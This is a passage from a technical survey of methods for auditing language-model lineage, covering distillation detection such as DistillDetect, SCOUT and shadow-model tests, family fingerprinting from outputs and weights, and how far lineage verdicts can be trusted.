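Rawat and colleagues use two rules to choose a teacher from the candidates' scores. One picks the candidate with the highest mean score. The other sorts each candidate's scores from highest to lowest, compares the candidates' scores at each rank, and picks the candidate that wins the most ranks, so a few extreme scores can't decide the result. The published accuracies use whichever rule did better, which an auditor can't determine without knowing the true teacher. The choice of rule made little difference in the controlled study, where the true teacher won almost every rank.

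### Testing the lead

An auditor who named the teacher in advance, perhaps because the developer disclosed it, can count the prompts on which that teacher scores highest among all $K$ candidates. If every candidate were equally likely to score highest, the count would follow a binomial distribution with probability $1/K$, which gives an exact p-value. With four candidates and 200 prompts, a teacher that scores highest on every prompt has $p = 0.25^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-121}$, the smallest value Rawat and colleagues report for their controlled students.

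Such a number rules out chance but little else. If the true teacher were missing from the pool, a candidate with a slightly similar style might also lead on most prompts.

The margin test is for an auditor who doesn't know whether any candidate is the teacher. For each prompt, let $d_i$ be the top candidate's score minus the runner-up's, with both places decided by mean score. The average of $d_i$ is the margin $\delta$. The test compares it with a threshold $\tau$, which the auditor has fitted on students with known teachers:

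$$t = \frac{\delta - \tau}{s_d / \sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ is the number of prompts. In the example above, $\delta$ is 0.30. If $s_d$ is 0.40, $N$ is 200 and $\tau$ is 0.25, then $t$ is 1.77 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. The auditor multiplies this by $K - 1$ to correct for having picked the best of several candidates. The result is 0.08, so the auditor abstains.

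If the threshold were zero, the same margin would give a $t$ of 10.6. With 200 prompts, even a trivial lead is statistically significant, including for models that were not distilled.

When the differences are far from normally distributed, DistillDetect replaces the $t$-test with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. It accepts a teacher only if two separate prompt sets both pass and point to the same candidate.

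### Students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-3-8B, each of which answered about a thousand mathematics prompts from OpenMathInstruct or s1. Of the 24 students, the researchers kept the 19 that outperformed their base models on two mathematics benchmarks. They also added Gemma 3 27B to the candidate teachers as a decoy.

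Students trained on one prompt set were tested on prompts from the other. Every answer was cut at 2,048 tokens so that its length couldn't be used to identify the teacher. The table shows how many students each method matched to the right teacher.

| Method | Llama 3.3 (7 students) | Qwen-3 (6 students) | GPT-OSS (6 students) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Likelihood of the least probable tokens | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
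| Likelihood adjusted for compressed length | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Response length | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Overlap of word sequences | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| DistillDetect | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

Several of the failed methods seem to work very well when tested only on Llama's students. The second and third come from membership inference, the field concerned with detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

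DistillDetect's choice of prompts mattered little. With programming prompts in place of mathematics, it still identified all 19 teachers.

The choice of checkpoint mattered more. For students built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a checkpoint from the previous Llama generation worked as well as the exact starting point, provided it was also instruction-tuned. With checkpoints without instruction tuning, DistillDetect still recognised Llama as a teacher but never GPT-OSS. The subtraction then measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and distillation. Rawat and colleagues call the method reasonably robust to the choice of checkpoint, but that seems too strong, since identification of GPT-OSS fell from 100% to zero.

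Picking the right candidate is also easier than accepting it with confidence. With thresholds fitted on students of the other base models, the margin test accepted the true teacher for all twelve students of GPT-OSS and Qwen, but for only one of Llama's seven. It accepted no false teacher when the researchers removed the true one. GPT-OSS and Qwen supplied long reasoning with their answers and Llama did not, which may be why its students' margins were small.

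The signal appears very early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved a Qwen2.5 1.5B student after every 16 examples and audited each version. After 32 examples, DistillDetect ranked the true teacher first, whichever of the three it was. Because the learning rate started near zero, the version saved after 16 examples was identical to the base model. DistillDetect therefore needed only one effective update to identify the teacher.

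A correct match therefore doesn't show that a student copied heavily. The experiment also doesn't show that 32 of the teacher's answers would be detectable if mixed into a large dataset, because these students trained only on the teacher's answers.

### Public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Seven released models gave a more realistic test. Six were DeepSeek's own distillations of R1 into Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, from another group. There were ten candidate teachers, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and three versions of Claude. The auditors did not know the full training data or the instructions used to produce it.

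DistillDetect ranked R1 first for all seven models on both prompt sets. Word-sequence overlap alone was right for a third of them. Subtracting the overlap with an earlier checkpoint's answers raised that to 100%, although the same correction had worked poorly on the controlled students of GPT-OSS.

The margin test accepted R1 for six of the seven, with thresholds fitted on the other models. It abstained on s1.1-32B because R1's lead on OpenMathInstruct was too small, even though R1 came first on both sets. After the researchers removed R1 from the pool, the test accepted none of the remaining candidates.

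### Hidden reasoning and unusual instructions

These results depend on including R1's reasoning. R1's responses to s1 prompts averaged about 5,100 words, of which the final answer took up fewer than 300. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, DistillDetect identified R1 for none of the models, although random guessing would be right a tenth of the time. The students had learned to reason at length, so the subtraction probably favored candidates whose reasoning was still visible over R1 with its short answers.

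This seriously limits the audit in the cases behind most public accusations. OpenAI's service, for example, returns only a summary of o1's reasoning. A provider that suspects someone of copying its model can run the audit with the full reasoning from its own records, but an outsider can't.

A developer can also change the teacher's style by asking for a particular format. By default, Llama 3.3 70B used "Step" headings in all 200 OpenMathInstruct answers that Rawat and colleagues checked, about seven times per answer. They then gave Llama a detailed template that changes its style and trained four students on the outputs. DistillDetect, which queried Llama without the template, identified it as the teacher for only two of the four students.

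To recover the signal, the researchers showed each candidate a few of the student's own answers before asking the question, so that every candidate wrote in roughly the student's format. This raised the number of correctly attributed students by only one, to three of four, and the Gemma student was still misattributed. The share of ranks that Llama won barely changed, from 65.9% to 67.1%.

### A cue from unusual characters

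OpenAI's o1 and o3 often use characters, such as the bullet "•", that are outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Unicode, a wider standard that includes these characters, gives each one a numerical code, so a program can write the bullet in plain ASCII as `\u2022`.

Rawat and colleagues took o1's answers to 100 prompts and wrote each one both ways, then ran DistillDetect on both versions. If the student learned o1's habit, it should have improved more on the version with the original characters. The measure is

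$$\Delta_{\text{ASCII}} = \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{ASCII}} - \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{Unicode}}$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average of $\ell_S - \ell_R$, the DistillDetect score with its sign reversed. Four students trained on o1's answers had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma models that were unlikely to have learned from o1 ranged from −0.073 to 0.037.

The two groups don't overlap, but three of the nine comparison models had gaps significantly above zero, so testing for significance alone would have wrongly identified them as distilled. Rawat and colleagues call the measure "a cue rather than standalone evidence" because it uses only 100 prompts from one set. The experiment also can't distinguish o1 from another teacher that favors the same symbols, because all four distilled students had learned from o1.

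### Comparison with SCOUT

Jang and colleagues ran DistillDetect on the twelve descendants of R1 that they had used to test SCOUT. As the earlier checkpoint, they tried both the original Qwen mathematics model and the version DeepSeek released after training it on R1's answers. The table counts the descendants that each method attributed to R1.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
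|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, no checkpoint | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, already distilled checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On mathematics, DistillDetect with the right checkpoint matches SCOUT's count. It gave R1 the best score on 94% of the OpenMathInstruct prompts, while SCOUT did so on 71%.

If the earlier checkpoint was already distilled from R1, both terms of the subtraction contain R1's influence, so it cancels and only the effect of the later training remains. An auditor could easily choose such a checkpoint by mistake, because a developer may describe its starting point as an open model without mentioning the earlier distillation. The method does not detect this error.

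The failure on conversation is harder to explain. R1 had the best score on 36% of OASST1 prompts, well above the 10% expected by chance, but its mean score was never the highest. The earlier checkpoint may be the cause. It is a mathematics model, so later training might have improved its prediction of any model's conversation, and by more for some candidates than for R1. Extra prompts wouldn't fix that, and DistillDetect's results on Dolly got worse as Jang and colleagues added prompts.

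SCOUT's developers also tested DistillDetect on their own students with known teachers. DistillDetect detected 11 of 19 mathematics students and 13 of 19 conversation students, while SCOUT detected 18 and 15. After the teacher was removed, DistillDetect made three false acceptances in mathematics and five in conversation, and SCOUT made none. Rawat and colleagues obtained a better mathematics result for DistillDetect with a similar design, with 13 detections and no false acceptances, but this is still fewer detections than SCOUT made.

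### Training shadow models

An auditor with no earlier checkpoint can train copies, called shadow models, for comparison. The auditor trains them under known conditions, some with the suspected teacher's outputs and some without, to learn how each kind behaves.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, give a worked example with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student's base model. They trained 50 shadow models on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions, using a random half of the 500 questions for each model.

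They then measured how probable each model found the teacher's reasoning. For question $i$, they fitted one normal distribution to the values from the distilled shadows and another to the values from the independent ones. The evidence from that question is a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

where $g_i$ is the suspect's average log-probability per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distilled shadows average −0.9 on a question and independent ones −1.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect at −0.95 gets a $\lambda_i$ of 0.25, or odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of distillation.

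On single questions, Chen and Du's measure separated distilled from independent models with an AUC of only 0.67, but its sum over all 500 questions, $\Lambda$, separated them perfectly. So did the sum of a measure that records only how often the model's most likely next token matches the teacher's.

The sum can't serve directly as odds, because evidence from different questions may be correlated. Chen and Du therefore rank it against the $M$ independent shadows:

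$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadows with } \Lambda \text{ at least as high as the suspect's}}{M + 1}$$

With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. To reach 0.001, the auditor would need 999.

The method's assumptions limit it more than its cost does. The auditor needs questions from the suspect's training data, so in practice the provider must have kept the logs and know which account was responsible. The suspect must also have gone through the same training procedure as the shadows. Finally, none of Chen and Du's independent models had learned from a different model's reasoning, so a low p-value may show only that the suspect learned to reason from some model, not necessarily this one. A third set of shadows, trained on a different teacher, would test that.

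Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, and weakened it more when a Mistral model did the paraphrasing. The test still flagged every paraphrase-trained suspect at the 5% level. Replacing the distilled shadow models with ones trained on paraphrased text restored a clear separation.

Distillation Lineage Inspector (DLI), which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2026, also uses shadow models and can work from text alone. According to Jang and colleagues, it checks one suspected teacher rather than searching a pool, and its text-only version requires the auditor to distil shadow models and then train an auditing model. It therefore suits an auditor who has a specific suspicion and enough computing power, but no token probabilities from the suspect.

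### Tracing single sentences

All of these methods give one result for a whole model. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a known teacher and traces which sentences in a student's new answers come from it.

They take an answer that the distilled model wrote and feed it to three models: the teacher, the original student from before distillation, and the distilled model itself. Each gives every sentence a probability, calculated as the geometric mean over its tokens. Call these $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_D$. Two thresholds, $\alpha$ for small differences and $\beta$ for large ones, sort the sentences in this order:

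1. If all three probabilities are within $\alpha$ of one another, the sentence is shared.
2. If $p_T - p_S$ is greater than $\beta$, it comes from the teacher.
3. If $p_S - p_T$ is greater than $\beta$, it comes from the original student.
4. Otherwise it is boosted, meaning that teacher and original student rate it about equally and distillation has changed its probability, usually upwards.

For example, with $\beta$ at 0.2, a sentence that the teacher rates at 0.80 and the original student at 0.35 counts as the teacher's.

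Liu and colleagues applied this to two models distilled from R1 and to LIMO-v2, which had several teachers, using questions from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Teacher sentences appeared most often near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. An auditor who has to shorten answers should therefore keep the openings, as both SCOUT and DistillDetect do.

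Inherited sentences were related to whether answers were correct. In LIMO-v2, correct answers contained more teacher sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. But in the two smaller R1 students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers.

The method needs token probabilities from the teacher, which rules out most closed models. It also can't establish which model was the teacher, because another strong reasoning model might also assign the same sentences much higher probabilities than the original student does. The method would then attribute those sentences to that model.

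### Matching the method to the access

An auditor with a public student and a reliable pre-distillation checkpoint can run both DistillDetect and SCOUT. If the two methods disagree on mathematics prompts, the checkpoint is the first thing to verify. If they disagree on conversation prompts, SCOUT has the better record.

| What the auditor has | Suitable method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
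|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the student and a pool of candidates | SCOUT | The closest candidate, or an abstention | Sensitive to the pool and the pattern filter |
| The same, and certainty that the teacher is in the pool | Pattern classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues | The most likely candidate | Always names somebody; poor on conversation |
| Token probabilities from the student and a pre-distillation checkpoint, plus candidates' text with full reasoning | DistillDetect | The candidate whose text gained most, or an abstention | Fails with a distilled checkpoint or hidden reasoning |
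| The same token probabilities, and a suspicion of o1 or o3 | Unicode comparison | Supporting evidence only | Some undistilled models also show a gap |
| Text only, one suspected teacher, and computing power | DLI | Whether the evidence fits that teacher | Needs shadow models and a trained auditing model |
| Token probabilities, logs of the suspected queries, and computing power | Shadow test of Chen and Du | A p-value for one suspected teacher | Assumes the suspect's training procedure; untested against rival teachers |
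| Token probabilities from a known teacher, the original student and the distilled model | Sentence tracing of Liu and colleagues | Which sentences the teacher explains best | Can't identify an unknown teacher |

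## Testing whether two models share an origin

Two models can be related even if neither learned from the other's answers. Suppose one company fine-tunes a Llama model on legal documents and another fine-tunes the same model on medical ones. An auditor checking whether either product was trained on another model's answers would find nothing, but both started from identical weights. To detect this kind of relation, the auditor has to test whether the two models descend from one base model or belong to one family, regardless of whose answers they were trained on.

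### Treating continuations as genes

Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how often each gene variant, or allele, occurs in them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies the same calculation to language models. It treats a model as a population, a context (the opening of a text) as a gene, and the possible continuations as alleles.

The method samples many continuations of each context from both models. Let $P_1(a \mid g)$ be the share of the first model's samples in which continuation $a$ follows context $g$. The similarity is

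$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance is $-\ln S$. If the two models use every continuation equally often, $S$ is 1. If they never produce the same one, it is 0. Suppose that, after a single context, one model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, while the other does the reverse. Then $S$ is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and the distance is 0.75.

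Models divide text into tokens differently, so Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token. They settled on 128 contexts and 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 short queries per model.

Neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. It joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats. The tree's branches exactly matched the published history of five Mistral descendants. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, members of most families clustered together. *LLM DNA* (2025) later built trees using a different measure of distance between outputs and generally recovered the order of generations, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates.

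A biological tree has living species at its tips and extinct ancestors at its forks, but Mistral 7B is still in use, so the algorithm puts it at a tip beside its own descendants. An auditor therefore can't tell from the tree which of two close models came first.

Models trained on similar data can also appear to share an origin. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models come from different developers, but they were mixed together in the tree. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

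### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares 165 models by their answers when asked to choose something at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3's most common answer was 53. Bruckner gave the models ten such tasks, including naming a random animal and flipping a coin, in four languages. Most models answered each version 30 times, and collecting all the answers cost under $35.

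Bruckner measured the difference between two models' answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. Bruckner averaged the divergence over the 40 combinations of task and language.

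Of the 163 models that had a relative in the set, 59.5% had a nearest neighbour from their documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. But when Bruckner grouped the models into a tree and cut it into 19 clusters to match the number of family labels, the clusters hardly matched the families. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and families was 0.023, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

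These results are compatible because a nearest-neighbour test needs only one relative close by, while clustering needs the whole family to be close together and separate from other models. For example, a family of six models could consist of three close pairs, each surrounded by another company's models. Every model's nearest neighbour would be a relative, but any cluster containing all six would also include other companies' models. The labels also made clustering look worse than it was, since one of the 19 "families" was a collection of 17 models from unrelated companies.

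Accuracy varied greatly between families. In the table, precision is the share of models assigned to a family that belonged to it, and recall is the share of the family's models that the method found.

| Family | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (Zhipu) | 12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 12 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 16 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT | 21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Claude | 12 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
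| Qwen | 30 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 11 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

A match to GLM was always right, while a match to Gemini was wrong more often than not.

Later training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. But Cogito v2.1, which another company trained from a DeepSeek base, was still closest to three DeepSeek models.

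The most striking match was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its distance from an open Qwen3 model was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two halves of a single model's answers (0.140). *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used different questions and found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbours among 94. Parikh points out that this doesn't prove one was derived from the other, and Writer has not named a base model. An evaluator would still be unwise to use either model as an independent judge of the other.

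Parikh's method scores how probable the new answers are, given each known model's past answers. With 40 one-word answers, it identified the exact model 92.5% of the time and the right family 96.0% of the time. On the same set of questions, this scoring was right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Divergence did worse partly because one or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution.

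Parikh's 96.0% isn't comparable with Bruckner's 59.5%, because Parikh's reference set included the model being identified. Most of its correct family identifications came from identifying the exact model. Bruckner left the model out and looked for a relative, which is what an auditor has to do with an unfamiliar model.

### Changes in how a model runs

The same weights can give different answers under different settings. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) lists sensitivity to random sampling among the weaknesses of output-based fingerprints, and Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *DISTDNA*. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by 0.975 on average, more than the 0.943 separating different models of the same family.

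Their method, DistDNA, collects several responses to each prompt and converts them to vectors that represent their meaning. It then compares the two models prompt by prompt:

$$d^2(A,B) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big[\bar{k}_i(A,A) + \bar{k}_i(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}_i(A,B)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the number of prompts, and $\bar{k}_i(A,B)$ is the average similarity between A's and B's responses to prompt $i$. The distance is small if A's responses resemble B's as much as A's responses resemble one another. To allow for unknown settings, DistDNA stores eight fingerprints of each known model, collected under different settings, and uses the nearest.

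With 20 prompts and four responses to each, DistDNA identified the exact model out of 115 in 81.3% of cases, or 89.9% with a trained classifier. But a distance threshold that accepted about 95% of known models also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones, and a learned rejection rule only reduced that to 52%. DistDNA can therefore find the closest known model, but a match is weak evidence that the tested model is that model or a relative of it.

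The hosting company can also affect the result. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, and in ten pairs the two hosts' versions differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. In Parikh's audit of 96 services, one that advertised Llama 4 Maverick gave Gemma 4's answers, identified itself as Gemma 4 and billed for Gemma 4's token counts. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release.

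### Inherited mistakes

Two models' agreement on an unusual wrong answer is better evidence of a shared origin than their agreement on an easy question, which many models answer correctly. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) built a test on this principle, starting from 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

The test keeps questions that the source model gets wrong by a wide margin in probability, choosing the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The suspect model then answers the best 40 questions four times each, with the four options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the source's choices. The auditor needs token probabilities from the source but only text from the suspect.

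In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as the original on 39 of 40 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B matched the original on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. It detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that falsely linked 1% of unrelated ones.

Four earlier methods had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.67. They did worst when the source received plain text and the suspect received chat-formatted prompts. When both received plain text, one of the four reached 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An auditor who can control the prompt format may therefore not need Stemma.

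Zhang and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated, although Alibaba made both and Bruckner gives all Qwen models the same label. Their related groups also include distilled models, so a high score could mean that two models are related either through their weights or through their training text.

### A shortcut that failed on new models

Commercial services report how many tokens each prompt contains. Two models with the same tokenizer should have the same counts, apart from a fixed number of tokens for hidden formatting. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether comparing these counts could identify model families. He sent 30 texts to both models in a pair and took the difference between their counts for each text. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference, so differences of 7, 7, 7 and 9 would score 0.75.

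Chen divided 24 pairs of models into a development set and a holdout set before the formal data collection. On the 12 development pairs, every related pair scored at least 0.79 and every unrelated pair at most 0.53. He fixed the threshold at 0.725, between the two groups, and then tested the holdout pairs.

Six of the 12 holdout pairs produced too little data because services limited or blocked requests or left out the token counts. The test recognised two of the four remaining related pairs, a sensitivity of 50% (95% confidence interval 15% to 85%). It correctly rejected both unrelated pairs, but two cases are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably.

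DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had passed in development with a score of 0.79, but dated versions of the same two models scored 0.43 in the holdout. Chen attributes the drop to a family being a broader category than a shared tokenizer and prompt format. More development pairs would have helped only if they had included relatives with different tokenizers and prompt formats.

The same thing could happen to any fingerprint whose threshold comes from a few familiar families. Validation therefore needs a threshold fixed beforehand and kinds of relatives that the test's developer hasn't seen. Chen also reports the pairs he couldn't score. He doesn't count missing data as a difference, because that would have made unreachable models look unrelated.

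### Family resemblance in style

Models from one family often have similar writing habits. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) compared the frequencies of parts of speech in text from several families. The early LLaMA models had nearly the same profile at every size, but models from the BigScience project differed markedly from one another. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for chat changed its profile, though its architecture stayed the same. The evidence for family resemblance comes mostly from comparing plots by eye, so it gives no error rate for deciding whether two models are related.

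Related models can also be easy to tell apart. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a linear classifier on word and character frequencies, punctuation and message length. It was 98% accurate at identifying which of six models had taken part in a conversation, and 95% accurate at distinguishing GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B. A classifier's ability to tell two models apart is therefore no evidence that they are unrelated.

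In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) tried to identify which model family wrote a text instead. The researchers, who work at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-written text, trained three classifiers of different designs on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models. They accepted a label only when all three classifiers agreed. On 200,000 test texts, precision was 0.9988 and the classifiers disagreed on about 1%.

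They then tested the classifiers on texts from four models outside those families. The classifiers disagreed on all of Grok-1's texts, 99.3% of phi-4's and 65% of Mixtral's, but unanimously attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's to OpenAI.

As with ATLAS, this doesn't establish a teacher, because OpenAI's style may only have been the closest of the few the classifiers could choose from. The classifiers disagreed about phi-4 even though Microsoft's technical report on the model names GPT-4 as a teacher, so disagreement among classifiers is not evidence that a model is independent.

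### Reading the weights

If both models' weights are public, an auditor can test descent much more directly by comparing them. The order of the hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, so if two models were trained from separate random starting weights, unit 17 of one would resemble unit 17 of the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't reorder the units.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into an exact test for models with the same architecture:

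1. In each layer, pair every unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, so that total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. If the models started independently, the pairing is a random shuffle, which gives a p-value $p_\ell$ for layer $\ell$.
3. Combine the $L$ layers by comparing $-2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom.

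The p-values are valid regardless of the data either model was trained on. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, even though one descendant of Llama 2 had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing next-token probabilities did not reliably separate related pairs from unrelated ones. By that measure, Code Llama was further from its ancestor, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were.

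Someone who wants to hide a model's descent can defeat the exact test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that still works after such reordering and also works across architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its p-values were correct on independent pairs, but they have no mathematical guarantee. Another method, REEF, compares internal activations to detect fine-tuned, pruned or compressed copies, according to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026).

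These tests cannot show that a model trained on another's text. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their weights were randomly initialized separately, even if one later learned from the other's outputs. They trained two OLMo models from different initializations on the same dataset, and the exact tests correctly found no relation. A weight test on the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs should detect their descent from Qwen but would provide no evidence that they learned from R1.

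A developer can also look for traces of its own training data in another model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of independence that use the order of a model's training documents. The tests require a record of that order, which few developers publish, and are costly to run.

### The relation that matters for a judge

A judge reads text, so a random start it shares with the candidate can affect its scores only by giving the two models similar habits or preferences. But if R1 judged a Qwen model trained on R1's answers, a weight test would show the two as independent, even though this setup is the most direct case of preference leakage.

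To check for judging bias, an evaluator should first establish who wrote the training text, and then whether that writer and the judge belong to the same family. Weight tests can help establish family when both are open models. Similar outputs are a reason for caution even when the history is unknown, though whether similarity predicts a judge's favour has to be tested separately. An evaluator can reasonably reject a judge because of any one of these relations, but shouldn't clear one because a single test found nothing.

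## How much a lineage verdict proves

When an auditor's method accepts DeepSeek's R1 as a model's teacher, it has found that R1 led the other candidates by more than a threshold. The claim that the developer trained the model on R1's answers is much stronger, and could be false if the true teacher wasn't among the candidates, if the teacher was a relative of R1, or if the threshold didn't suit the models involved. The lack of a match is also hard to interpret, since later training can hide the traces of an earlier teacher.

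### A missing teacher

If the candidate pool lacks the true teacher, the auditor may accuse the wrong company even when the p-value is tiny. Jang and colleagues ran DistillDetect on their mathematics student models after removing each one's true teacher from the pool. In one audit, a wrong candidate still beat the runner-up by more than the threshold, with an adjusted p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-60}$, because it did match the student better than the other remaining candidates.

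SCOUT also gave some wrong candidates significant leads, but never the same candidate on both prompt sets. If the results differ between prompt sets, the teacher may therefore be missing from the candidates. The auditor can also remove the winner and repeat the audit. If the method then accepts the runner-up with a similar lead, the first acceptance was weak evidence too.

### Close relatives in the pool

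Jang and colleagues audited seven public students of R1, each against a pool of ten candidates, then repeated the audit with the other six students added to each pool. The table shows how many of the seven students each method attributed to R1.

| Method | Ten candidates | Six relatives added |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern classifier | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 6 | 1 |
| Solar | 7 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, with a pre-distillation checkpoint | 7 | 6 |

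Models distilled from R1 write like one another as well as like R1. SCOUT corrects for how close a candidate usually is to other models, but it applies the same correction to every suspect model. Jang and colleagues prove that such a correction can't generally remove an affinity specific to one suspect and one candidate. DistillDetect probably did better because it measures what changed during distillation.

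The same error occurs with image generators. The classifier in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) was worst at rejecting unfamiliar fine-tuned versions of familiar models, which it confidently assigned to a known sibling.

An evaluator can often accept this ambiguity, because a verdict of "R1 or one of its students" is already a good reason not to use R1 as the judge. Someone enforcing R1's terms of use, however, would need to know which model it was. An auditor can group known relatives before the audit and give the verdict for the group.

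### Several teachers, or teachers that taught each other

SCOUT and DistillDetect each attribute a student to a single teacher, but developers often use several. Rawat and colleagues tested DistillDetect on X-Coder, a programming model trained on data from several reasoning models, including R1 and a large Qwen model. Of those two, only R1 was in their pool of candidate teachers, so the test couldn't show whether DistillDetect would detect both. Similar scores for two candidates might mean that both taught the student, that they are related, or that neither taught it.

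Candidates may also have learned from one another. If B learned from A and the student learned from B, the student may resemble A without having been trained on A's text. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that teachers trained on the same data can also share a footprint. Some developers have one model write the answers and another rewrite them before training, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

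Release dates can rule out some of these possibilities, because a model can't have learned from a teacher that didn't exist yet. The auditor needs the date of the exact version, since a later revision may have learned from a newer teacher.

### Later training on another teacher

Fine-tuning on a second teacher's answers can replace the first teacher's fingerprint. Jang and colleagues tested this with students whose first teacher they knew. After enough further training, SCOUT identified the second teacher for every student. When the researchers removed that teacher from the pool, SCOUT identified the first one no more often than chance. DistillDetect also switched to the second teacher for most students.

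Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories, $h_1$ and $h_2$, using only the model's current text. Jang and colleagues show that the auditor's average accuracy over the two histories is at most

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_{h_1}, P_{h_2})}{2}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of text that the two histories produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.2, no method that uses only text can be right more than 60% of the time.

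The experiment doesn't show that the two distributions become identical, so a better method might still find the first teacher. As Jang and colleagues write, "non-detection does not establish non-use". An abstention means only that the current evidence supports none of the candidates.

### Thresholds for unfamiliar teachers

Rawat and colleagues measured how well DistillDetect's threshold transfers to students not used to set it. The threshold had to separate audits whose pool contained the true teacher from an equal number in which the researchers had removed it.

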